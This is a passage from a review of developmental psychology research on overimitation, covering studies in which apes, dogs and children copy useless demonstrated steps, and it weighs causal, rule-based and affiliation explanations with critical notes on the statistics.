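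An ape might leave out a useless step because it sees that the step is useless, or because it is bad at copying unfamiliar actions. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, reviewed experiments with apes that had grown up among people or had training in language or imitation. These apes copied better than other apes, but they were still much worse than children at new actions and at gestures without objects. Even with simple, familiar actions, children of two and a half were almost twice as accurate. So the bonobos may have been unable to copy what they saw. This explanation works less well for Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees, because they copied the useless step when the box was opaque.

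In the 2007 version of the head-touch task by Buttelmann and others, chimpanzees copied unusual actions more when the demonstrator's hands were free. Those actions worked, so the study can't settle whether the same animals would overimitate by copying a step that did nothing. *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes* concludes that apes in general attend only to the results of a demonstration, though it finds some suggestive evidence that apes raised by people copy actions more.

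Dogs also overimitate, which contradicts the idea that only humans do. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, gave 81 pet dogs the chance to get a ball out of a bucket by pushing off its lid. Before each of four turns, most of the dogs watched their owner crouch and step into an open box on all fours, push the lid off the bucket with their nose, and step into the box again. Stepping into the box did not help get the ball. One group of dogs had already tried both the box and the bucket, another had only walked past them, and a control group saw no demonstration.

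Dogs that knew the task responded to the box about as often as dogs that didn't, but they tended to get the ball first and go to the box afterwards. Mackie and Huber infer that these dogs knew the box would not produce the ball and copied for another reason, perhaps a social one. Dogs new to the task more often went to the box first, possibly because they thought it would help them get the ball.

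The timing has simpler explanations too. Dogs that knew the task got the ball in 82% of their turns, compared with 69% for those that were new to it, so they had more opportunities to visit the box afterwards. Their owner and the experimenter had also encouraged them to step into the box during their earlier experience, so they may have gone back because people had wanted them there before.

How much the dogs copied depends on what counts as copying. Mackie and Huber gave one point for walking up to the box while looking at it, two for touching it, three for putting one to three paws inside and four for stepping in completely. Each dog could score twice per turn, once before it got the ball and once after. The table shows their published counts under increasingly strict definitions of copying.

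| Standard for copying | Dogs that knew the task | Dogs new to the task | Dogs that saw no demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approached the box | 77 of 200 (39%) | 86 of 224 (38%) | 48 of 224 (21%) |
| Touched it | 32 of 200 (16%) | 49 of 224 (22%) | 16 of 224 (7%) |
| Put at least one paw inside | 13 of 200 (7%) | 15 of 224 (7%) | 6 of 224 (3%) |
| Stepped in with all four paws | 9 of 200 (5%) | 7 of 224 (3%) | 5 of 224 (2%) |

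The demonstrations clearly drew the dogs to the box, but the dogs rarely did what their owners had done, and only slightly more often than dogs that had seen no demonstration. Seeing their owners crouch in the box may simply have made them curious about it, so their approaching it doesn't show that they copied a useless action.

### How the measurements differ

Mackie and Huber say that dogs overimitate less than children, and compare 49% and 59% in two earlier dog studies with 70–80% for the children in Horner and Whiten's experiment. They may well be right, but these figures don't support the claim, because the dog figures are percentages of dogs, while the children's figure is the percentage of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole. If every child used the top hole three times and the front hole once, the group would score 75%, even though every child had overimitated.

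Other studies are just as hard to compare, because each measured something different.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Horner and Whiten | Share of stick insertions that went into the useless hole | 75–80% for children with the clear box |
| Whiten and colleagues | Whether visitors did all, part or none of the useless sequence | 84 of 100 did at least part |
| Frick and colleagues | Whether children circled the jar completely before they touched the pipe cleaner | About a third did |
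| Mackie and Huber | How closely dogs approached or entered the box | 38–39% of opportunities after a demonstration |

Many researchers record only whether a child performed the useless action. Marin and colleagues object that this treats a child who taps once the same as one who taps three times, as the adult did, and often ignores the order of the actions. This matters most if overimitation is supposed to explain how children learn customs. Some prayers require a set number of repetitions in a set order. A child who did each part once in any order would not have learned them, but would still get a perfect score for copying under yes-or-no scoring.

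Horner and Whiten had no baseline group of children who saw no demonstration. At the zoo, 15% of visitors who saw no demonstration performed at least part of the useless sequence, so a few of the children in Horner and Whiten's study might have used the top hole without being shown. That is too few to explain their result, but it could matter in studies where fewer children copy.

Hoehl and colleagues call choices like these "hidden factors", because researchers may not realise how much they affect the results. Others include how many times children see the demonstration and whether they see it live or on video. Horner and Whiten thought that repetition might have made their useless steps look deliberate. In an earlier study, three-year-olds who saw a single demonstration left out a useless action if the adult had said "Oops" after it. The zoo visitors also saw only one demonstration, and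 most copied it, so repetition can't be essential when nothing suggests a mistake.

What the experimenter says after the demonstration could also change what children do. The children in the Kalahari study heard only "Your turn", which they could easily have taken as an invitation to do the same thing. In other studies, experimenters tell children to do the task however they want. Children also ask questions and sometimes try to correct the adult, but Marin and colleagues point out that researchers rarely report these remarks or their own replies. If a child asks whether she has to do the tapping part and the experimenter just smiles, she may decide that she does.

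Rewards also make copying hard to interpret, because studies often don't say whether children knew they could keep the prize or what they thought they had to do to earn it. A child who thinks the prize is for opening the box can skip the useless step, but one who thinks it is for doing the task properly has a good reason to copy everything. The zoo study largely avoided this problem because visitors expected only a note, which they had seen someone read and put back.

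It is also unclear how much copying depends on who is in the room. Hoehl and colleagues describe two studies in which children aged about three to five could open the box in private after the experiment seemed to be over. In one study they kept copying the useless steps, and in the other they mostly stopped. In another experiment by McGuigan and colleagues, adults who had seen two people perform all five useless actions copied about four of them when one or both people stayed, and about three when both left. The difference was not significant, but with only 36 adults, the comparison can't rule out an effect of the audience.

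The tasks are less varied than the number of studies suggests. Frick and colleagues estimated that around 60% of overimitation studies up to 2017 had used Horner and Whiten's puzzle box. The demonstrator uses the same stick for both the useless and the useful steps on that box, which may draw attention to everything done with it. Marin and colleagues add that very few tasks lack a visible result, although many customs do. They give the example of Nahua children in Mexico who help to prepare bread for their ancestors on the Day of the Dead. Unlike children opening a box, these children can't see whether they have succeeded in welcoming the spirits, so they can't tell which steps they could leave out.

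## Do children copy useless steps because they believe the steps work?

A child who watches a stick hit the barrier inside a clear box can see that the stick never reaches the prize, but she may still suspect that hitting the barrier does something. Hoehl and colleagues point out that children familiar with remote controls are used to things working without a visible connection, so they might think a bolt on the outside of a box works the same way. If they do, they copy the useless step for the same reason as the useful ones, to get the prize.

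Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, made the strongest claim that children believe the useless steps work. They argued that when a child sees an adult deliberately act on an unfamiliar object, she automatically takes the action as a sign of how the object works and changes her beliefs to match, even if she can see evidence against it. They called this automatic causal encoding. Adults often do the same on purpose. If you watch a colleague hold down two buttons on an unfamiliar photocopier, you will probably hold down both. This is a good way to learn about tools that nobody could work out by looking, but it gives the child a false belief when an adult adds a useless step.

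Whiten and colleagues describe a looser version, "copy all, refine later", as a useful habit of copying everything at first and dropping the unnecessary parts with experience. They say that on both accounts people assume the extra steps are needed, even if they can't say what for. But copying everything would make sense even for a child who seriously doubted that the steps were needed. Suppose a step takes *c* seconds, the probability that it is needed is *p*, and leaving it out when it is needed wastes *L* seconds. Copying it saves time on average whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If a tap takes one second and a failed attempt wastes 30, the child should tap even if she thinks there is only a 4% chance that it matters. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, treat the choice of which steps to copy as a problem of statistical inference.

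Both versions predict that children will stop copying a step once they have clearly seen someone succeed without it. Automatic encoding also predicts that praise, warnings and hurry will make little difference, because a child can't leave out a step she believes is necessary.

### Training children to spot silly steps

Lyons and colleagues tried to discourage children from copying useless steps. They first trained 63 children aged three to five with familiar see-through containers that held toy dinosaurs. For example, the experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out the dinosaur. He then asked the child which of these actions were necessary. He praised children who recognised that tapping with the feather was unnecessary and corrected those who didn't.

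He then brought in an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object with a toy turtle inside. He got the turtle out using both useful and useless steps, told the child to get it out however they wanted, and left the room. The useless step was removing a bolt from one object, the Puzzle Box, and turning a metal basket halfway round on another, the Cage.

The children performed these steps much more often than a comparison group of 62 children who had the same training but never saw him open the objects. For the Puzzle Box, the published statistics correspond to 36 of 38 children using the useless part after a demonstration and 6 of 55 without one. The effect was smaller for a third object, the Dome. Children who had been best at spotting useless steps in training, such as tapping a jar, copied just as much as the others.

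Some children watched the experimenter turn the basket by an awkward handle near its centre, and 78% of those who copied the turn found an easier grip. Lyons and colleagues argue that children who cared this much about efficiency would have skipped the turn if they had thought it was useless. That doesn't follow, because a child who sees turning the basket as part of a game can still choose the easiest way to turn it.

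Next, the experimenter told the children that the study was over and gave them a prize. He pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back for the next child, and asked them to check while he hurried off to do other things. Copying fell significantly for the Puzzle Box but not for the Cage or the Dome. The published test corresponds to 15 of 30 children dropping the useless step and none taking it up. They still used the useless part about four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

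Lyons and colleagues stress how many children kept copying, but half stopped after being told that the study was over, without seeing a new demonstration. If those children had first removed the bolt because they couldn't help believing it was necessary, hearing that the study was over should not have changed their minds. Some who stopped may have learned more about the box from opening it themselves, and some who continued may have just been repeating what had worked a few minutes earlier. In the similar study by McGuigan and Robertson, children mostly dropped the useless steps once the experiment seemed to be over.

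The best evidence for automatic encoding comes from another 29 children, whom the experimenter warned directly. He reminded them of the feather, said he might do "something that's silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. He repeated this before he left the room. The warned children did not copy significantly less than the unwarned children. For the Puzzle Box, the figures correspond to 12 of 15 warned children copying.

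A child might have taken "have to" to mean that the rules required a step, but the training makes this less likely, because the experimenter had explained that he had to take the lid off or the dinosaur would not come out. However, with only 15 warned children, a moderate drop from the earlier 95% could easily have gone undetected.

### Two containers and a gap

The same 29 children had also seen an object called the Igloo, which had two halves. The experimenter did something useless to one half and took a turtle out of the other. Some children saw the halves joined by a connector, and the rest saw a gap between them. Lyons and colleagues expected the gap to matter because even three-month-olds seem surprised when one object appears to affect another without touching it.

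The odds of copying were about five times as high when the halves were joined as when there was a gap between them. With the gap, children did not use the useless part significantly more often than 25 children who had seen no demonstration. This is hard to explain if children copy simply because they enjoy it or want to please the adult, since the gap did not stop them from copying for either reason. But the sample was small, and the difference between the joined and separated halves would not have been significant if one fewer child had copied when they were joined.

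Hoehl and colleagues mention later studies in which children did copy actions on something unconnected to the prize. In those studies the experimenter stayed in the room, and some children also heard that this was the way people did it. Hoehl and colleagues think this social pressure explains the difference, partly because Lyons and colleagues had told children not to do anything silly and extra. But the children saw the Igloo before they heard that warning, although the training had already taught them to look out for useless steps.

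In a follow-up by Lyons and others in 2011, which Hoehl and colleagues also describe, children raced an orangutan puppet to get a prize. They kept losing because they stuck to the inefficient method. A child who believed the extra steps were necessary would behave this way, but so would one who thought everyone was supposed to play by the same rules. The children also left out steps the demonstrator seemed to have done by accident. This fits automatic encoding, which applies only to deliberate actions, but it also fits most other explanations.

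### What children say about the steps

If children believe that a useless step works, some of them should be able to say so. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) tested this by asking children, before their turn, what they planned to do. According to Hoehl and colleagues, most planned to do both the necessary and the unnecessary actions. They could explain what the necessary action was for, but many said they did not know why they would do the unnecessary one. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, report that 10% of the five-year-olds gave a causal reason for the unnecessary action and the other 90% could not justify it.

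This counts against the idea that children form a definite false belief, unless the belief is one they can't put into words. It is less of a problem for "copy all, refine later", because many children were unsure whether the action was needed, as you would expect if they were copying it to be safe. The 10% figure also covers only children who went on to copy, so we can't tell from it whether those who left the action out saw it differently. Kenward and colleagues thought that children learn such actions as things one ought to do, and children in a later study protested when a puppet left one out.

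Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton used objects so simple that children were unlikely to misunderstand them. They showed 94 children aged five to eight how to take toys out of boxes, build a tower of blocks and fold a paper fan. Each of the five demonstrations included a pointless movement, such as tapping a box's lid twice or turning a block all the way round before placing it. The experimenter asked the children to be as quick as they could, but 62% still copied at least one of these movements.

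Children who watched the demonstrator in person copied an average of 2.9 of the five movements, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video. Both groups saw the same actions on the same objects, so a false belief about how the objects work doesn't easily explain the difference. Younger children often learn less from videos than from people, but this gap reportedly shrinks by age three. Copying also rose with age, though only among children who watched in person. If children copied because they misunderstood the objects, we would not expect older children to copy more.

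Afterwards, the children rated the actions on a five-point scale from sensible, marked by a smartly dressed man, to silly, marked by a clown. Children who had copied a pointless movement rated it as sillier, relative to a useful action from the same demonstration, than did children who had left it out.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the analysis treated trials as independent although the same child could contribute up to five. In a related analysis, each extra point on the silliness rating was associated with only about 15% higher odds of copying. The children also gave their ratings after their turn, so performing the movement may have made it seem sillier, and some may have taken the clown to mean "funny" rather than "useless". The causal accounts predict that copiers would find the movements more sensible, and there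 is no sign of that even if these problems explain the whole difference.

The study does not directly test automatic encoding, though, because Lyons and colleagues proposed it for unfamiliar objects. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton accept that mistaken ideas about causes may still explain copying in children under five.

### Showing children the short way

Researchers can also let children see somebody succeed without the extra steps. Schleihauf (2018), in *Why do we imitate nonsense?*, reprints a 2014 study in which Hoehl, Zettersten, Schleihauf and others did this with 99 five-year-olds. They used a clear box containing an opaque tube of magnetic marbles. An adult clapped, pushed a lever on top of the box, tapped a magnetic rod against one palm and used the rod to press a button on the side, none of which had any effect. The adult then lifted a flap and pulled out a marble with the rod.

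After the child took a turn, a second adult got a marble using only the flap and the rod, and then the child took another turn. In one group, both adults were friendly and talked to the children. In the other two groups, one of the adults was a stranger who ignored them. The children were always alone for their turns and could get the marble however they wanted. The table gives the average number of useless steps they performed, out of four.

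| Who showed the long way | Who showed the short way | Useless steps after the long way | Useless steps after the short way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly adult | Friendly adult | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| Stranger | Friendly adult | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Friendly adult | Stranger | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Children who had seen no demonstration performed 0.40 useless steps on average. The long demonstration raised this average by a similar amount whether or not the adult had spoken to the child, so children did not need friendly attention to copy. Friendly attention mattered more when an adult showed the short way. Children who learned the short way from a friendly adult dropped many of the useless steps, while those who learned it from a stranger mostly kept them.

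The researchers think this is hard to reconcile with automatic encoding. If children had pushed the lever because they thought it worked, seeing anyone succeed without it should have corrected them. But the friendly adult said "Watch!" or "Look!" when a child's attention wandered, and the stranger did not. Some children may have missed that the stranger skipped the lever, and they would then have had no reason to change their minds about it.

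The friendly adult's advantage is also less consistent than the paper suggests. The paper reports that useless steps fell to the level of the untaught children in both groups that learned the short way from a friendly adult. But one of those groups, which had watched the stranger first, still performed more than twice as many useless steps as the untaught children. That difference narrowly missed the usual significance threshold, and the researchers were using a stricter one.

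The steps that children copied most often fit the causal account better. After the long demonstration, 59 of the 84 children pressed the button and 58 pushed the lever, but only 25 tapped the rod on their palm and two clapped. The lever and button were attached to the box, so they looked more likely to have an effect.

### Showing the short way first

In a later study, published in 2018, Schleihauf, Hoehl and others replaced the opaque tube with a clear one. Children could now see that the lever and button did not move the marble, but they copied about as much as before. Even after a stranger showed them the short way, they still performed more useless steps than untaught children.

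The researchers then reversed the order. Children first watched an adult use only the flap and rod, and got a marble the same way themselves. According to Hoehl and colleagues, the children performed none of the useless steps. A friendly adult then showed them the long way. A few children adopted some of the extra steps, but on average the group performed no more of them than untaught children did. This was true whether they had learned the short way from a friendly adult or from a stranger.

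Habit alone may not explain why these children stuck with the first method that worked, because many children in the 2014 study switched when a friendly adult showed them a shorter one. Children seem to have been more willing to drop steps than to add steps they knew were unnecessary. Habit doesn't predict this difference, but the difference makes sense if knowing what the steps do affects whether children copy them.

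Children may find their own experience of a device particularly convincing. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study by Wood, Kendal and Flynn in which some five-year-olds explored a box before anyone showed them a method, while others first watched a puppet open it. When both groups later saw useless steps, the children who had explored the box copied them less.

Knowing a shorter way doesn't always stop children from copying the longer one. The ten Kalahari children who had opened all three boxes by hand still copied every useless action afterwards. Hoehl and colleagues offer another explanation for why it matters which way children see first. Children who see the short way first may treat the task as getting the marble, while those who see the long way first may conclude that how they get it is important. Both groups might then understand the box equally well but have different goals.

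Some copying cannot come from a mistaken belief about how to reach the goal. In a 2015 study by Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins, which Hoehl and colleagues describe, an adult performed useless actions after reaching the goal. Children often copied these actions too, although they came too late to help.

### Blanket copying and deliberate choice

Schleihauf explains these results by proposing that children copy in two ways. When they first see how to use something, they often copy everything that might matter without questioning it, which she calls blanket copying. Once they become aware of another way, they can decide whether to keep the extra steps, which she calls reflective copying. Their choice may depend on who showed them, what they hope to achieve or whether the steps are fun.

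Her account keeps the idea that children copy everything first and refine it later, but drops the claim that they can't help it. It would explain why who demonstrated the long way mattered little, while who demonstrated the short way mattered more. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports a similar pattern. Children copied prosocial and antisocial people equally at first, and preferred the prosocial ones only once they knew the task had several solutions.

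In some other studies, the social setting affected copying from the first demonstration. Schleihauf suggests that the type of action explains this. Levers and buttons usually do something, so children may copy actions on them without thinking, whereas a tap on the surface of a box looks less useful and may prompt children to choose whether to copy it. She predicts that older children will copy such taps less than younger ones, because older children can more easily see that the taps are useless. But Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton had already found that, among five- to eight-year-olds who saw taps and similar movements in person, the older children copied them more.

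Being able to see how a box works may matter more as children get older. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, children aged four to seven watched people open either an opaque or a transparent box. Only the six- and seven-year-olds copied more when the box was opaque and when they had learned that the person using the inefficient method had been taught. Horner and Whiten's three- and four-year-olds also copied about as much with the clear box as with the opaque one. Older children seem better at using what they can see to decide which steps they can leave out.

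The causal account is therefore most convincing when a young child sees an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object that could plausibly affect it. She may copy the step without believing that it works, as long as she can't rule it out and copying takes little effort. But the account can't explain why an eight-year-old would stroke the lid of a box she understands, or why a child would repeat an action that the adult performed after the prize was already out, so these children must want something besides the prize.

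## Do children treat useless steps as rules or as ways to belong?

A child who copies an adult's tap on a box she knows how to open may think that tapping is part of the game, or she may want to be like the adult. Psychologists call the first explanation the normative account and the second the affiliation account. On both accounts, the child can see that the tap does nothing to release the prize but copies it anyway. So to tell them apart, researchers have looked at what children do besides copying, such as whether they object when somebody else leaves out the tap.

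### Ringing the bell or playing the game

In *Why do children overimitate?*, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) describe the normative account using A for a step that does nothing, B for the step that works, and E for the effect. In one of their games, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box (A), then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope (B) and rang a bell (E).

A child who sees an adult do A and then B, followed by E, can describe this in two ways. If the adult was trying to bring about E, B is enough and the child can leave out A. If the adult was doing an activity that consists of A, B and E, a child who leaves out A hasn't done it properly. Similarly, in football, carrying the ball over the line is easier than kicking it there, but it doesn't count as a goal under the rules.

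Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *Over-imitation is not automatic*, add that a child can remember an action both as ringing the bell and as doing A-B-E, and choose between these descriptions when she knows what the task is. A-B-E includes ringing the bell and is also a slow way to do it. In *The Rationality of (Over)imitation* (2018), Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy trace overimitation to this ability to see an action at several levels of a goal hierarchy, and link it to children's growing understanding of social as well as causal constraints. That would help explain why older children copy more useless steps even though they understand objects better.

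On its own, the schema can fit any result. If a child copies A, researchers can say she saw the task as doing A-B-E, and if she doesn't, they can say she saw it as bringing about E. They can test the schema only if they can influence which description the child uses, which they usually do by naming the whole sequence.

### Correcting a puppet

Suppose the child has copied step A and then sees a puppet skip it and still ring the bell. Her response should depend on why she copied the step.

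| Why the child copied A | What she should do when the puppet skips it |
|---|---|
| She thought the bell needed it | Accept it, and skip A herself next time |
| She wanted to be like the adult | Nothing, because only her own behaviour matters |
| She thought it was part of the game | Correct the puppet |

Kenward (2012), in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative*, found that preschoolers criticised someone who left out an unnecessary action. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy then tested whether such criticism depends on how the adult introduces the game. They showed three games to 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds. In the bell game, the adult first rang the bell for some children, then said she would show them something else, called "daxing", and performed an unnecessary action and a necessary one. For the others, she just said that she was going to ring the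 bell and performed the same actions. After the child's turn, a puppet played twice, once with the unnecessary action and once without it, and then the child had another turn.

Children hardly ever objected when the puppet included the unnecessary step A. When it left A out, they clearly objected 29% of the time, and about half of the children objected at least once. Most of these objections used the language of rules, such as "No, you must do it like this". Children objected more if the adult had called the game daxing, both overall and after the bell had rung, when they could see that A was unnecessary.

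The adult also asked whether the puppet had played correctly. More often than chance, five-year-olds said it had played incorrectly when it left out A and correctly when it included A, whether or not the game had a name. Three-year-olds mostly said it had played correctly either way, although they may have found the question difficult.

The causal account can't easily explain these results. Children had watched the bell ring without A, yet all but one copied A at least once afterwards, even though A involved an object separate from the bell. But copying fell from the first turn to the second, so seeing the short way had some effect.

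The normative account has a problem too. Naming the game changed how often children objected but made no significant difference to how often they copied. If children who were less inclined to see A as a rule copied it about as often, something other than a rule must explain at least some of their copying. Keupp and colleagues suggest that these children saw A as the adult's personal habit and still worth copying, as children might copy a footballer's goal dance. This is reasonable, but it is close to the affiliation account. Copying may also have been so common already that a name could hardly increase it.

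The 2015 study was designed to make a difference easier to detect. The experimenter told 32 children that she would sometimes do things that were "extra and silly", and practised spotting them with the children. She then gave them tasks such as finishing a puzzle. After putting in two loose pieces, she showed the children "daxing", which combined a useless action with getting a piece out from under a transparent cup. Every child saw the same kind of demonstration with a made-up name. Only the experimenter's request afterwards varied, and it was either to dax or to find a puzzle piece.

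The 29 children with complete data performed the useless action on 42 of 58 turns when the adult asked them to dax and on 17 of 58 when she asked only for the result. On six of those 17 turns, the child explained that they were daxing anyway. This strongly supports the schema, because the same children included or left out the useless action depending on which activity the adult named. Keupp and colleagues concede that a child who wants to please the adult would also do what she asks, but that child still has to work out that daxing includes the useless action and finding a puzzle piece doesn't.

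In a second experiment, 30 other children watched a puppet leave out the useless action. Seven of 15 children objected at least once when the puppet had said it was going to dax, compared with two of 15 when it had said it was going to collect a puzzle piece, not to dax. The researchers report this difference as significant, but their test is unreliable for such small groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits them better, gives a p-value of about 0.11. The larger 2013 study found a difference in the same direction, so the effect of the name is probably real, but 30 children are too few to estimate its size well.

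The children may also have been correcting the puppet's language. A puppet that says it is going to dax and then does something else has misused a word the child has just learned, like someone who calls a cow a horse. A child who corrects it for this reason still sees A as part of daxing, but she wouldn't necessarily think that people who just want the puzzle piece ought to do A. Children's behaviour in the other condition suggests that most of them don't think this.

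### The ritual stance

In everyday life, adults rarely name an action before they do it, so children need other ways to recognise a custom. Researchers studying the ritual stance try to identify them. In this theory, a child who takes an instrumental stance looks for a physical reason for an action, while one who takes a ritual stance looks for a reason in custom. The theory predicts that the second child will copy more exactly, because she can't work out which parts of a custom matter by looking at what they cause.

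One cue is several people doing the same thing. Herrmann, Legare, Harris and Whitehouse (2013) studied this in children aged three to six. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025), children copied more faithfully after watching two people perform the actions side by side than after watching one person perform them twice or two people take turns. The children who copied more faithfully also tended to explain their actions in terms of convention.

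This is a sensible cue to use. One person may tap a box because of a weak grip, a personal habit or bad aim. Two people are unlikely to have the same habit and act on it at the same moment, so it is more likely that they learned the action from a common source. But both could be tapping to release a hidden latch, so acting together is better evidence against a slip than against a physical cause.

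Watson-Jones and others (2014) studied a second cue, an end state that matches the start. If an adult picks up a peg, turns it over and puts it back in its place, there is no new result that could explain the action. However, the adults who watched the cartoon character Tim jump about gave similar explanations whether or not he ended up where he had started. Perhaps returning everything to its place matters mainly because it leaves no visible outcome.

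The third cue is wording. Clegg and Legare (2016) and others have found that children copy useless steps more when an adult presents them as the way people do something than when she presents them as a way to get a result. But an adult who says that everyone does it this way has told the child that the steps are a convention, so the child needs to understand and believe her but doesn't need to infer the convention from what people do. The experiment with two people acting side by side is more informative about that inference.

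Repeating an action or adding redundant movements may also prompt the ritual stance, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. Causal opacity may prompt it too, although a child who copies an opaque action may simply assume that it works.

Rizvanović and her co-authors tested whether seeing people cooperate affects children's copying in the same way as seeing people act identically. They showed 101 children how to get a sticker out of a large wooden box, using a method that included a useless step. Some children watched one person and others watched two people working together. The useless step required coordination in only some of the demonstrations. Children copied it at similar rates after watching one person or two, and coordination made little difference. The researchers had expected the most copying after a coordinated performance by two people, because children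 might see it as a shared way of doing things.

This is compatible with the earlier finding because the two people in that case acted in parallel on separate objects, while the two here were helping each other get a sticker. Their shared goal may have made their actions look practical. The box was also opaque, so some children may have copied the useless step because they thought it helped. Still, the result suggests that seeing people do something together isn't enough for children to treat it as a custom.

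Children can also see a rule where nobody intended one. Some children in the bell group objected to the puppet although the adult had mentioned only the result. Keupp and colleagues call this "promiscuous normativity" and compare it to children's tendency to assume too readily that things have a purpose.

### Copying to belong

In *The Social Side of Imitation*, Over and Carpenter start from the premise that people depend on their groups. They argue that a child who copies can communicate "I am like you" or "I am one of you", and that this often matters more to her than the result. Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, likewise thinks children overimitate to identify with others in their cultural group.

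In Over and Carpenter's account, a child may want to learn a skill, to connect with someone, or both. A child who only wants to learn, trusts her own ability and feels little pressure will tend to copy just what works. If she wants to be like the other person or feels she has to fit in, she will copy everything. This would explain why the same child can copy selectively in one situation and faithfully in another, but researchers need a way to identify her goal before they see what she copies.

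Nielsen and Blank (2011) influenced children's social goals by changing which adult was in the room. Children aged four and five watched one adult open a box with useless steps and another open it efficiently. They then copied the useless steps more when the adult who had used them was present than when the other adult was. All the children had seen both methods, so a difference in what they knew about the box doesn't explain the result. The children might also have inferred that the adult who stayed wanted to see her own method, in which case they were following an unspoken request.

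Children sometimes make sure that the person they are copying can see them do it. *I wanna be like you* (Dragon and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Altinok and others in which a barrier stood between five-year-olds and the person who had shown them an action. The children performed the action above the barrier, often less accurately than they could have behind it. They would have had no reason to do this if they had only been practising a skill.

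Feeling left out may also increase copying. In a 2009 study by Over and Carpenter, children copied an adult more faithfully after watching videos in which a group of shapes excluded one shape, even though nobody had excluded the children themselves. Later studies used real or staged rejection, with less consistent results. Watson-Jones and others found that five- and six-year-olds copied more accurately after members of their own group had rejected them. But Testa and others found this pattern only in younger preschoolers, while older ones copied more useless steps when the other players in a ball game had included them.

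Pressure from other people can strongly affect children. Over and Carpenter describe an experiment in which four-year-olds heard other children give an obviously wrong answer. The four-year-olds gave the same answer on about 40% of trials when they answered publicly, but almost never when they answered privately. Copying useless steps is different, because the children in Horner and Whiten's study used the useless hole even after the experimenter had left the room. Either they had another reason to copy, or they wanted to be like her even when she couldn't see them.

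### Who children copy

If children copy to belong, they should care who they are copying. In the studies that Dragon and colleagues review, children overimitated more when the person they were copying was familiar or similar to them. But a child may copy her mother more than she copies a stranger because she feels closer to her mother or because she trusts her mother to know how things work, and familiarity alone can't separate these explanations.

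Experimenters can avoid some of this problem by putting children into new teams, since being on a child's team doesn't obviously make someone better at opening boxes. Gruber and others did this, and Dragon and colleagues cite Gruber's study as evidence that preschoolers overimitate members of their own team more. The study's title makes a more cautious claim, that group membership influences social identification more than it influences overimitation. Schleihauf and others put children on the same team as one of the adults, but this did not affect whether the children kept using her useless steps after seeing a shorter way.

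Children can also prefer their own group's way even when they have reason to dislike its members. Wilks and others showed four- to eight-year-olds two equally inefficient ways to complete a task, one used by their own group and one by another. Most chose their own group's way, whether its members had behaved well or badly. This fits a desire to belong to a group better than a desire to be like a nice person. It also fits the possibility that children think each group has its own rules.

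Studies with robots and puppets also test whether children copy useless steps to affiliate. Children overimitate humanoid robots about as much as people or less, depending on the study. In at least one experiment, they also copied puppets less than people (*Children over‐imitate adults and peers more than puppets*). The affiliation account predicts less copying of robots, but so does any account in which children consider who is likely to know the right way to do something. The fact that children copy robots at all suggests that they don't need a human companion to please, though they may treat the robot as one.

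Dragon and colleagues asked whether infants who prefer people to robots also overimitate more. They showed 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months how to get a toy out of each of three boxes, including one useless action per box. In a separate task, infants watched a video of a woman and a robot holding up identical soft toys, then reached for one of two real toys placed below them. If wanting to connect with people drives overimitation, infants who chose the woman's toy more often should also have copied more of the useless actions.

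There was no such link. Infants copied the useful actions 89% of the time, so they had been paying attention, but only 29 of them (40.8% of those scored) copied at least one useless action. On average, infants reached for the woman's toy and the robot's toy about equally often.

This result is weak evidence about whether affiliation drives overimitation, because the preference task may not have measured affiliation. Infants made a choice on only about two of the four trials on average, and may often have just grabbed the toy they liked. There was also no comparison group that handled the boxes without a demonstration, so it's unclear how many infants would have lifted or tapped a box anyway. The researchers treated the few infants who copied the useless action on the third box as statistical outliers and dropped those scores, which left no copying on that box in the analysis. This was odd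 because the study was meant to measure such copying, but including the scores did not change the conclusions.

In an earlier study, Dragon and Poulin-Dubois found no link between preschoolers' overimitation and their social abilities, as rated by their parents in a questionnaire. Children may overimitate to connect with a particular person without being more sociable in general. If so, studies of general sociability can't easily test whether children overimitate to connect with others.

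### Belonging and other people's mistakes

Wanting to be like an adult gives a child a reason to copy that adult, but not to object when a puppet behaves differently. If you wear the same trainers as a friend because you admire her, you don't tell strangers that they have put on the wrong shoes. To explain the protests, the affiliation account must also assume that everyone ought to be like the adult, which would mean the child is following a norm. Keupp and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't follow from the account.

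Correcting the puppet could be a way to get closer to people, but that doesn't explain why children objected mainly when the puppet had said it was going to dax. A child who wanted to help the puppet fit in would presumably want it to do so whether or not it had said this. Children might also have wanted to show the adult that they were on her side. This is less likely because she was looking away and pretending to write, though she was still in the room.

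Over and Carpenter treat affiliation and rules as overlapping explanations. They think that when children want both to learn and to belong, they learn norms, or "how we do things here." They cite a study by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello in which children objected when members of their own group broke a convention but not when outsiders did. If the children had thought the rule applied to everyone, they should have corrected outsiders too. So belonging may help determine who a rule applies to, even if it can't explain why the rule exists.

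Keupp and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate the two motives. An adult would establish that daxing includes A, and then somebody the child wants to please would ring the bell without it. The child would then be asked to dax while that person watches. A child who follows the rule should include A, but one who wants to be like that person should leave it out.

### When copying costs something

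In a study by Keupp, Bancken and others (2016), the useless action sometimes destroyed something valuable that belonged to somebody else. Children copied the action less often in this case than when it did no harm, but they still copied it more when the adult had presented it as a convention than as a way to get a result. They also criticised others less for leaving it out when it was destructive.

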